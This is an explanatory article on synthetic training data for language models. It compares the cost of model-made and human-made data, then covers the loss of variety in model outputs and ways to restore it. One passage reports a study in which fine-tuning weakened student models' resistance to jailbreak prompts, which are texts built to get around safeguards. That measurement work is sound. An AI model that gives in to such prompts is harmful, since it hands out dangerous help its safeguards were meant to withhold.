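Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) gives GPT-4's launch price as 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written. OpenAI's page for the old model, *GPT-4*, lists the same rates as $30 and $60 per million. At those rates, each attempt would have cost 4.5 cents to generate and 4.8 cents to judge, or 9.3 cents in total. With 80% of attempts kept, that comes to 11.6 cents per kept example.

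The table's prices for the end of 2026 are for GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| Teacher and judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Generating, per attempt | Judging, per attempt | 50,000 kept examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 / $60 | 4.50 cents | 4.80 cents | $5,813 |
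| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | $8 / $40 | 2.40 cents | 1.76 cents | $2,600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | $0.66 / $1.98 | 0.13 cents | 0.12 cents | $157 |

Output tokens from the best closed models cost only a third less than GPT-4's did at launch in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model it describes at the same price as GPT-6.2 Astra. The large saving comes from switching to an open-weight model, which produces the same dataset for about one thirty-seventh of the 2023 price.

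Making a dataset is rarely urgent, so a team can usually get a discount by running jobs in batches or at off-peak hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half the standard rate, and a similar discount would cut the GPT-6.2 Astra bill to $1,300. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists batch jobs on its open-weight Kimi K3 at 60% of the normal price. DeepSeek's rates in the table are for off-peak hours, and at peak hours the bill would double to $314. Repeated text, such as a scoring guide at the start of every prompt, can also cost much less once the provider has stored it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 instead of $8 per million tokens of stored text, plus a fee for storing it.

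Response length can affect the cost more than any of these discounts. If the teacher writes reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, generation alone costs about $1,260 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $25,250 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Providers generally charge for a model's reasoning even when they hide it, and customers can't use hidden reasoning as training data.

Two models with the same list price can produce very different bills because they may use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) cites July measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which Kimi K3 used so many tokens that comparable tasks cost 50% to 70% more than on GPT-5.6, despite similar rates. It also reports that recent Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. Solvimon sells billing software, so it has a reason to stress these complications,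 but a team can check its own case by running a few hundred examples and looking at the bill.

### When judging costs more than writing

In *Human or Synthetic?*, a November 2026 study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues published an unusually complete account of their costs. They made two sets of preference pairs, one of helpful conversations and one of summaries of Reddit-style posts. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project wrote the conversations, posts and candidate responses. The open-weight Qwen3-32B chose the better response in each pair.

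| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate examples | 214,528 | 154,432 |
| Pairs kept | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost of generation | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Cost of judging | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Cost per kept pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |

Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on conversations, or more than 98%. The judge was a larger model that cost about six to seven times more per token. It also voted 32 times on every pair, with the responses in random order, and wrote nearly 400 tokens per vote on average.

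Most of those votes probably added little, because on average 92% of the votes on a pair of conversations agreed with the majority. Four votes per pair, two in each order, would have cut the cost of judging to about $132, but might have produced more wrong labels on close pairs. A compromise is to start with one vote in each order and pay for more only when the two disagree.

The order of the filters also affected the cost. Banerjee and colleagues removed about half of the conversations with cheap rules before judging the rest. Judging every candidate would have cost about $2,130. For pipelines like this, the formula should divide the judging cost by the share of judged examples that survive, and the generation cost by the share of all generated examples that survive.

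### Costs outside the token bill

Neither the formula nor the Georgia Tech bill includes the labor cost of designing the pipeline. Someone had to notice that the generator opened posts with phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post", then write rules to remove them. In early tests, the researchers also found that reusing the same posts in many pairs let a few posts dominate the dataset. These faults are easy to fix once someone has read enough of the output to find them.

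For the 50,000-example dataset, suppose an engineer spends two weeks on the pipeline and a specialist then checks 500 examples, taking five minutes over each. The team also trains 20 trial models. To evaluate each one, GPT-6.2 Astra makes 2,048 comparisons in both orders, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 300 each time. The costs are as follows, with $90 an hour as the assumed price of both people's time:

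| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pipeline design, 80 hours | $7,200 |
| Specialist checks, about 42 hours | $3,750 |
| Evaluation of 20 trial models | $1,966 |
| Data from DeepSeek V4 Pro | $157 |

The data makes up about 1% of this total. Using GPT-6.2 Astra instead would raise that share to about 17%. For a dataset of this size, a team saves little by choosing the cheapest open-weight teacher, and a slightly better one could easily be worth the extra money.

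Training also adds to the cost. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 hours on NVIDIA A40 processors for all their experiments. Even at an assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour, that would cost about $4,800, compared with $3,193 for both model-made datasets together.

Designing a pipeline costs about the same for 5,000 examples as for 500,000, so it takes up a larger share of a small project's budget. Human annotation has fixed costs too, including writing guidelines, screening annotators and checking their work. But a team that needs only 200 labels can often collect them by hand before an engineer has finished building the pipeline.

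### What people cost

Prices for human work vary much more than prices for model work because the human tasks range from sorting tweets to reviewing medical advice. In AlpacaFarm, simulated preference labels were 45 times cheaper than crowd workers' labels. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a human label comparing two conversations costs $1.30, about 127 times their cost for a model-made conversation pair.

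Professionals charge by the hour, and companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit them for AI developers. Mercor's *Economics* pages give a pay range of $12 to over $200 an hour for AI trainers, and its *AI Trainer Salary* describes expertise and credentials as the biggest influence on pay. In January 2026, Mercor advertised $100 to $200 an hour for emergency physicians, $70 to $110 for software engineers and $100 for management consultants. By late November, Mercor reported an average contracted rate of $90 an hour.

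The developer pays more than the expert receives. According to the investment research company Sacra, payments to contractors make up 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. On that basis, an hour of work that earns the expert $90 costs the developer about $129 to $150, and a response that takes half an hour to write costs about $64 to $75.

| 50,000 examples | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Responses written and judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro | $157 |
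| Responses written and judged by GPT-6.2 Astra | $2,600 |
| Human preference labels at $1.30 | $65,000 |
| Responses that take an expert half an hour each | $3.2 million to $3.8 million |

These are different products, since a preference label takes much less work than a written response. Even so, at the prices in the table, few developers would commission 50,000 ordinary responses from doctors or lawyers. A team might pay $32,000 to $38,000 for 500 expert responses if it used them for testing or for questions on which its best model is unreliable.

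### Why spending on experts can still grow

Mercor's payments to experts grew even though models had already taken over most routine writing. The company reported paying contractors more than $4 million a day in November 2026, up from more than $2 million in earlier disclosures cited by Sacra. At $90 an hour, $4 million pays for about 44,000 hours of work. Mercor may have taken some of this business from competitors, so its growth doesn't show how fast the whole market is growing.

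Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* describes developers moving from large teams that ranked outputs, hired through companies such as Scale AI, to doctors, lawyers and PhDs at $50 to $100 an hour. The shift came as developers began training models for harder mathematics, science and reasoning. Another human-written email adds little once a model can write a good one, but a specialist who notices that a plausible treatment plan is dangerous adds something the model may not be able to produce.

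*Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a company profile for investors published by Contrary Research, lists several such jobs. Experts evaluate outputs, write preference data, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and write rubrics, the criteria that a judge applies. They also build environments for reinforcement learning, which are tasks a model can attempt repeatedly while software scores the results.

Developers can reuse a rubric or environment, which helps justify its price. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a contract-review task and its rubric, and each hour costs the developer $150. If the developer uses the rubric to score 10,000 attempts, the lawyer's work adds only 15 cents to the cost of each one. The rubric is more valuable because models can write attempts cheaply. Without those attempts, there would be little to score.

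Models also remain weak at some professional work. In results Mercor publishes for a legal benchmark of 1,749 tasks built by attorneys, the best model listed in November scored 27.4%. The best score on its accounting benchmark was 71.5%. A model that fails most of the legal tasks is a poor choice for writing the reference answers or grading them unaided. Mercor benefits when developers believe they need experts, but the gap between its legal and accounting scores suggests that this need varies considerably by profession.

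Total spending can rise even as people write a smaller share of the examples. The average hourly rate rises if specialists replace crowd workers, and new products require tests and rubrics in more fields. This could change if models become able to judge specialist work reliably, because developers would then need fewer experts to check it.

### An earlier test of the same trade-off

Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023), in *Distill or Annotate?*, compared two ways to spend a fixed budget on improving a small model. The first is to pay people to label more training data for it. The second is to train a larger model on a limited set of human labels, have that model label more data, and train the small model on the results.

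Distillation performed significantly better than human annotation in almost all cases on every task. The exceptions were at small budgets, where training the larger model left little money for labelling data with it, and sometimes cost more than the whole budget. On WLP, a task involving laboratory protocols, human annotation was better at $100.

Kang and colleagues asked whether to spend the next dollar on more human labels or on computing. Their teacher model had itself learned from human labels, so they did not compare purely human with purely model-made data. Today a team can rent a capable teacher that needs no extra training, which removes most of the fixed cost that favoured human annotation at small budgets.

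### Three students and a budget

Xu and Ritter also worked on the Georgia Tech study. This time they and their colleagues compared human and model-made preference data as alternative ways to spend a budget. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the two tasks. Each model went through SFT on the preferred responses, then DPO on the full pairs. They used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

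The human data for conversation came mainly from two public collections. In HelpSteer3, annotators compare assistant responses using written guidelines. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), preferences are inferred from Reddit comment scores. For summaries, the researchers used TL;DR, a collection that OpenAI built from Reddit posts.

At the assumed prices, each budget paid for the following numbers of examples:

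| Budget | Human examples | Model-made conversations | Model-made summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers also tested budgets of $200 and $300, and trained every student twice on different samples. They scored the students by having OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b compare each student's responses to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred responses in the test sets. The win rates are averages over the two training runs.

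For conversation, students trained on model-made data made most of their progress with the first few hundred dollars of data. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. Students trained on HelpSteer3 data stayed close to the untrained models at these budgets. With $13,000 of HelpSteer3 data, Llama and Qwen passed the best results from model-made data, but Olmo did not.

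For summaries, human data never caught up. Model-made data produced most of its gain within the first $100. Llama's best win rate was 72% with model-made data and 59% with human data at $13,000. Qwen had some ability to summarise before training, and small amounts of human data damaged it:

| Human summaries used to train Qwen | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
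| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Training on about 6,000 human examples only returned Qwen to its starting performance. Its final performance was still below what it reached with a few hundred dollars' worth of model-generated data.

Banerjee and colleagues think model-made data stopped helping because of its quality. One 8-billion-parameter model wrote every example and one judge labelled them, so later examples probably contained little new information. As Olmo's win rate fell, the share of its conversation responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A team can measure this share cheaply during training, though a low share does not guarantee that the student is still improving.

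### Why mixing did not help

A mixture might combine the variety of a large model-made set with the quality of human examples. The researchers tested this with a budget of $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. They needed such lopsided splits because model-made conversations are so cheap. Spending even 10% of the budget on them would buy about 14 for every human one. When 1% is spent on them, the mixture contains about 9,900 human conversations and 12,700 model-made ones.

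On average, no mixture clearly beat the better single source, and several did worse than both sources. On summaries, the Llama students trained on mixtures scored 52% to 56%, compared with 72% for those trained only on model-made data and 59% for those trained only on human data.

This is good evidence against splitting a budget between two general-purpose datasets and combining them. It does not rule out a smaller, more selective use of people. Ashok and May's students benefited from as few as 125 human examples, though the tasks were narrow. Banerjee and colleagues did not test having people write examples for cases where the student fails, but they suggest targeted human data for future work.

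Human datasets also varied in quality. With SHP, all three students fell below their untrained base models, and choosing better forums and larger score differences did not fix this. A Reddit comment can score well because it is funny or easy to find, and its style differs from an assistant's. HelpSteer3's annotators judged assistant responses directly, which probably explains much of its advantage. A low-quality human dataset can therefore be a worse purchase than a model-made one, however low its price.

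### How far the result can be trusted

*Human or Synthetic?* states in its abstract that human data needs a budget "roughly two orders of magnitude larger", or about 100 times, to close the gap on helpfulness. But the top budget of $13,000 is only 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which model-made data did well. The true factor could be much smaller, because the researchers tested no budgets for human conversations between $1,000 and $13,000. Llama and Qwen trained on human data may have overtaken the versions trained on model-made data well before $13,000.

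The small human datasets also gave the student very little training. With the 76 human examples that $100 buys, a batch size of 16 and two passes through the data, SFT updates the student only about ten times. The same $100 spent on model-made conversations gives more than 1,200 updates. Banerjee and colleagues describe the human sets at the lower budgets as too small for meaningful training. Repeating the examples more often or adjusting the training settings might have helped, and LIMA needed only 1,000 examples, though with a much larger base model. The results at $1,000 and below therefore probably understate what a team could do with human data.

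The human price of $1.30 comes from another project, in which Anthropic paid crowd workers to provoke harmful responses from its models. The labour cost at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The Georgia Tech researchers reached the same conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is narrow. A HelpSteer3 example averages 1,052 tokens, and comparing long responses carefully may well cost more. An expert billed at $150 an hour who spends five minutes on each pair would cost $12.50 per pair.

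For a general assistant, however, some human data is free to obtain. HelpSteer3 and TL;DR are public under permissive licences, so a team that can use them pays only for cleaning and training. The $13,000 figure applies when the team has to commission new labels, for example for a private product or an uncommon language.

A stronger generator might change the result in favour of model-made data. In the worked example, a response from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 5.2 cents after judging and filtering, about 1/25 of the assumed price of a human preference label. If the quality of these responses raised the level at which students stop improving, human data would need an even larger budget to catch up. A team would need to test this, since stronger teachers do not always produce better students.

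To check the judge's scoring, two of the researchers rated 50 comparisons per task themselves. On conversations, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. That agreement is too weak to show whether the judge was right about the summaries, the task on which model-made data had the clearest advantage.

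The judge's instructions may also have favoured the students trained on model-made summaries, because the prompt ranked conciseness and clean formatting above coverage and gave no weight to whether a summary read like human writing. Those students averaged 92 tokens per summary, compared with 213 for students trained on human data, so some of their advantage may come from learning to stop at the right point. A bias towards longer responses cannot explain the overall result, because students trained on model-made data wrote shorter responses on both tasks.

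Some preference leakage is also possible, because GPT-4o wrote many of the responses in Tülu 3's training data and the judge is another OpenAI model. The effect is probably small, since the two models are only distantly related. Repeating the evaluation with human judges would settle more than adding another model, especially for summaries.

These weaknesses affect the size of the gap more than the shape of the curves. A team with $13,000 and a similar task can start with a few hundred dollars of model-made data and train on increasing amounts until the student stops improving. If the results still aren't good enough, the team can next try a stronger teacher, since 10,000 responses from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $520 in the worked example. That leaves most of the budget for an expert to examine the student's failures and decide what further data would fix them.

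## Loss of variety in model-made data

Banerjee and colleagues' student models improved little after the first few hundred dollars' worth of model-made data, probably because later examples resembled earlier ones. Responses to different instructions may share wording, length and structure. A model may also give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same instruction. Researchers have documented both problems, but they disagree about how serious the repeated answers are and whether better training data would prevent them.

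### How to measure variety

Self-BLEU measures shared wording. BLEU, a score that translation researchers developed, counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other responses as the references, so a high score means a lot of repetition. Suppose a model gives three answers to a request for a metaphor about time:

1. Time is a river that never stops
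2. Time is a river that flows onward
3. Time steals what we forget to guard

Five of the seven words in the first answer also appear in another answer, as do four of its six two-word sequences and three of its five three-word sequences. The first answer's score is the average of these shares, 0.66. The second answer also scores 0.66, and the third, which shares only the word "time", scores 0.05. Self-BLEU for the whole set is the average of the three scores, 0.46. Some researchers subtract this from 1 and multiply by 100, which gives a diversity score of 54.

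Replacing the second answer with "Hours drift past like water going downstream" raises the diversity score to 97, although two of the three answers still compare time to flowing water.

Embeddings can catch such paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors $u$ and $v$:

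$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the river, water and theft answers had the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), though real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The similarity is 0.8 between river and water, 0.6 between water and theft, and 0 between river and theft, so the average is 0.47.

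Vocabulary growth shows how quickly new words keep appearing as a dataset gets larger. Heaps' law approximates the number of different words in the first $n$ tokens:

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) fitted this curve to responses that people and models wrote to the same collection of questions. For people, $K$ was 12.51 and $\beta$ was 0.6178. For GPT-4o, they were 21.00 and 0.5565. A small sample can hide a large difference in vocabulary. On these curves, people use about 3,700 different words in 10,000 tokens and GPT-4o uses about 3,500, but in a million tokens people use about 63,700 and GPT-4o about 45,800.

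Automatic measures agree only partly with people's sense of what counts as different. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had 11 people decide whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs differed in a meaningful way. Word overlap correlated with the majority verdict at 0.63, and embeddings at 0.78. LLM judges did better, at 0.90 to 0.94, when the prompt explained which differences matter for that type of task. The study was small and all the responses came from GPT-4o.

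Response length can also distort measures of diversity. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave 100 creative-writing requests to Llama-3.3-70B and measured how often it reused long phrases in different responses. It scored 1.89, compared with 0.55 for people. When the prompt limited each response to about the length of the human one, the model's score fell to 0.52.

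### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of repeated answers, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

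Different models also gave similar answers. In the detailed results for 25 models, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies but scored 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

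These results do not show why the models' outputs are alike. The models may have learned from the same web pages, from similar preference training, or from each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible explanations but do not test them.

A similarity of 0.8 is also less striking than it looks. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between pairs that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

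| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs in different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs that a language model labelled as different ideas | 54% | 20% |

The figures in the first row come from a sampling method designed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a real effect remains but is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of this criticism, describing the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline.

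Counting ideas directly avoids the problem of choosing a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 responses from the original models and in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer ones. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

Nobody has compared these figures with human answers to the same requests. The metaphor of time as a river dates back to antiquity, so a group of people might also choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but did not use the results as a baseline, because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

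*Artificial Hivemind* also gives a reason filtering could narrow a dataset further. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and LLM judges agreed less with people when the responses were of similar quality. If a reward model picks one of several equally good answers, its choice may reflect a bias toward one style. Repeating that choice over a whole dataset would remove good alternatives.

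### One teacher or several

Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether using several teachers preserves variety. They started with Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with human-written responses, and had 12 models write new responses. The models' responses averaged 243 tokens, compared with 79 for the human ones. On the diversity scale based on Self-BLEU, the models' responses averaged 79.6 and the human ones 89.2.

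That gap may largely reflect length. The main text describes the score as a comparison of each response with all the others, but an appendix table labels the same figures as variety within individual responses. The appendix seems right, since the students' scores range from 73 to 81 within responses and from 52 to 62 across them. A 243-token answer has more room to repeat its own words than a 79-token one. The average also seems to give extra weight to Llama, the least varied family. A plain average of the 12 models is 81.5.

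Model-written sentences were only slightly less varied in meaning than human-written ones, with an average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.951 for models and 0.971 for people. But the comparison used sentences from across the dataset, and most pairs would have come from answers to different questions. It could not detect a model that gives the same answer to one question 50 times, so the result does not contradict the findings of Jiang and colleagues.

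For the training experiment, Schaffelder and Gatt grouped the teachers by size. In each group, either a Llama model answered every instruction or four models from different families each answered a quarter of them. They used LoRA to further train the students, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

They measured the results mainly with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means the model gives a text higher probability, and a value of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. The table shows the original Llama's perplexity on each student's outputs and the student's own perplexity on unseen human responses from Dolly. The 8B student learned from small teachers and the 70B student from medium-sized ones.

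| Further training data | 8B: original Llama on outputs | 8B: student on human text | 70B: original Llama on outputs | 70B: student on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 8.33 | 1.20 | 5.94 |
| Llama's responses | 1.26 | 11.04 | 1.15 | 5.86 |
| Four models' responses | 1.38 | 6.88 | 1.26 | 4.42 |
| Human responses | 2.68 | 4.34 | 2.41 | 3.68 |

Training on responses from one teacher model made the students' outputs more predictable to the original Llama, while training on responses from four made them less predictable. The students with four teachers also predicted human text better. Schaffelder and Gatt interpret this as a broader distribution of outputs. Training on human responses had the largest effect on both measures, though those students had an advantage because the test set came from the same collection as their training data.

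The evidence for using several teachers is weaker than it appears from the table. The single teacher was always a Llama model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of using more teachers from the effect of using teachers that differ from the student. One Qwen teacher might have worked as well as four mixed ones. In addition, the perplexity of the outputs measures how far a student has moved from Llama's typical output, which is not quite the same as variety, since a student that always wrote the same strange sentence would score highly.

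A more direct measure, the diversity score across 100 sampled responses, gives a mixed result. The 8B student scored slightly lower with four teachers (53.0) than with one (53.7). The 70B student's score rose from 55.1 to 58.9 with medium-sized teachers and from 57.2 to 61.7 with large ones. Differences in meaning were not significant for any student. These results are a good reason not to train a Llama student only on Llama's responses, but they don't show that more teachers always help.

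### Refusals and self-preference

Changing the teachers also affected how often students refused harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt gave each student 1,120 such requests combined with jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An LLM judge scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. This table shows the percentage that scored at least 4:

| Further training data | 8B, small teachers | 70B, small teachers | 70B, medium teachers | 70B, large teachers |
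|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's responses | 66 | 64 | 22 | 30 |
| Four models' responses | 59 | 40 | 29 | 51 |

The figures were 38% for the 8B model and 14% for the 70B model without further training, and 54% and 48% after training on human responses. Every kind of data therefore weakened the students' resistance to jailbreaks, even though Dolly consists of ordinary questions and answers. Four teachers weakened it less than one did when the teachers were small, but more when they were medium-sized or large. The researchers suspect that several large models teach conflicting ways of refusing, but they did not test this.

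Without jailbreaks, the 8B student trained on human data gave seriously harmful answers to 47% of harmful requests, compared with 2% to 4% for students trained on model-made data. But many of its harmful answers were of little use. One response about stealing from an employer listed 52 nearly identical suggestions. With jailbreaks, the 8B students trained on model-made data averaged more than 4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.7 for the one trained on human data. Schaffelder and Gatt worry most about responses that are both harmful and well written. They used a Llama model as the judge and did not check its scores against human ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is still worth retesting refusals after any further training.

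The researchers also had the students judge pairs of news summaries, swapping the order of each pair. They measured self-preference as the score for summaries by the original Llama of the same size minus the average score for other authors' summaries. The 8B model's self-preference was 0.258 before further training. It fell to 0.193 after training on data from one teacher, 0.159 with data from four teachers, and −0.013 with human data. The 70B model's fell from 0.238 to between 0.115 and 0.179 with model-made data, and to 0.060 with human data.

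The near-zero result for the 8B model may mean that it was guessing, not that it had become a fair judge. It chose summaries from every source, human or model, 49% to 51% of the time. The test also did not control for summary quality. When the models scored one summary at a time, there was almost no self-preference to remove.

### Whether the habits begin in pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the base model already tends to repeat answers and that SFT reveals or strengthens this tendency. If the repetition comes from the instruction-tuning data instead, replacing that data should help.

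They first tested two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 after every stage of training. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the answers were already very similar after SFT, and preference training and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. The requests with the most similar answers after SFT usually still had the most similar answers after later stages. This suggests that preference training is not the main cause, but the SFT data may still be a cause, because models wrote most of its responses in both projects.

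To control that data, Fortier and colleagues next trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, whose responses are mostly written by humans, plus 30 metaphors written by Claude. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still came to favour one comparison for each topic except hope, where its answers were more varied.

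The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained again. If the metaphor used the comparison the student already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of 100 new answers. If it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was 1% to 12%. The student did not adopt implausible food metaphors from a single example. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the researchers repeated it five to seven times.

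Base models showed the same tendency without any instruction tuning. Given a plain prompt to complete a metaphor, Llama compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with the assistant-like phrase "Sure! Happy to help", it compared time to a river in 87% of completions. Olmo 3's base model used a thief in 85% of completions, and Qwen3's used one in 76%.

This suggests that a team building a dataset will not remove a model's most common answers by adding a few unusual examples. Deleting every river metaphor would not be enough either, since the student model can still produce one without having seen any in its training data. The team might need many different good answers to the same kind of request, though Fortier and colleagues did not test this.

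The researchers' conclusion that SFT can strengthen a habit but not introduce one goes too far. Seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, less than 1% of the training set, were enough to introduce a very odd habit. A teacher model that uses the same opening or structure in thousands of responses provides far more repetition. The experiments therefore don't rule out a teacher's habits spreading through data, especially habits of style, which the researchers did not test.

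Metaphors are convenient to study because each answer contains one easily counted idea, but a test of five topics on one 8-billion-parameter model cannot represent stories, advice or program design. The training set was also tiny by current standards, and the researchers changed individual examples rather than the overall mix of data. They also did not examine the pretraining text. Recent web pages contain a lot of chatbot writing, so some of a new base model's habits could have come from earlier assistants.

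### When uniform answers are fine

Uniform answers do no harm when a request has one right answer. A student model should name the same country whenever it is asked which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. But when the request is to name any Spanish-speaking country, several answers are equally correct, and always choosing Spain makes the data needlessly uniform.

Jain and colleagues divide requests into eight types according to which differences between answers matter. For a mathematics problem, the final answer should stay the same but the method can vary. For a story, a new plot or point of view matters more than new vocabulary. Answers to a history question can take different perspectives, but forcing a model to vary its answers could make it misrepresent events.

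A company that wants every customer reply to follow one template needs consistent training examples, and so does a team training a classifier or a model that calls software tools. Varied instructions are still useful in these cases, because users will phrase the same request in many ways.

### Remedies

Before paying to fix a lack of variety, a team can sample 20 or 30 responses to a few of its own open-ended instructions and compare them to see what repeats. Repeated openings or headings need a different fix from repeated ideas.

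Using several teacher models is a reasonable way to vary style and vocabulary, at least when the teachers and the student are large. It will probably do less to vary ideas, since Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. They warn that distilling from several models may provide less variety than teams expect.

There is better evidence for human-written instructions as a source of varied requests. Kambhatla and colleagues measured how much a standard compression program could shrink four sets of instructions, since repetitive text shrinks more. Two human-written sets, Dolly and No Robots, had compression ratios of 2.58 and 2.47. Instructions that models wrote for personas in the billion-persona project had a ratio of 2.84, and similar ones from Tülu 3 had a ratio of 3.20. Some repetition in the Tülu 3 set is intentional because it teaches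 models to follow formatting rules. Even with human instructions, a teacher model can still give its most likely answer to each one.

Giving a model a persona to answer as made its responses modestly more varied. DeepSeek-V3's responses had a compression ratio of 2.36 without personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. Cutting each description to its first clause, such as "a PR manager", gave 2.30, so the extra detail added little. Limiting the length of responses without using a persona gave 2.29. An older study, *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and its Impact on Training* (2024), found that personas made synthetic pretraining text more varied and improved benchmark results. That supports using personas to generate a broad range of documents, which is a different task from varying the answers to one request.

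An equally inexpensive change is to ask for several examples in one prompt. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that this reduced repeated wording by 25% to 28% and similarity in meaning by 22% to 28%, and that text classifiers trained on the resulting data improved. This makes sense because the model writes each example with the earlier ones in its context.

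Asking for originality had a smaller effect on ideas than on wording. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new versions of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective versions reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not measure quality. Jain and colleagues suggest a more specific approach, in which the model identifies the type of task and then receives instructions about what to vary, such as the plot of a story or the method in a mathematics problem.

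Base models produce more varied text than instruction-tuned models, but its quality is somewhat lower. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared several models before and after training on Alpaca's data. On a set of short instructions, Mistral-12B's base model had a Self-BLEU score of 12.7 out of 100 and an average quality score of 3.8 out of 5. Standard SFT raised these to 44.5 and 4.2, so the responses were better but much more repetitive. One compromise is to have a base model write rough drafts and an instruction-tuned model improve them. The base model's prompt needs care, because an assistant-like opening or a few stock examples can make its answers uniform too, as Fortier and colleagues showed.

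Klypa and Cherednichenko's own remedy leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Standard SFT keeps raising the probability of the token in the training example even when it is already high, which takes probability away from good alternatives. Focal loss, which researchers first used for recognising objects in images, reduces this pressure. If the student gives the correct token a probability $p$, its loss is:

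$$L = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

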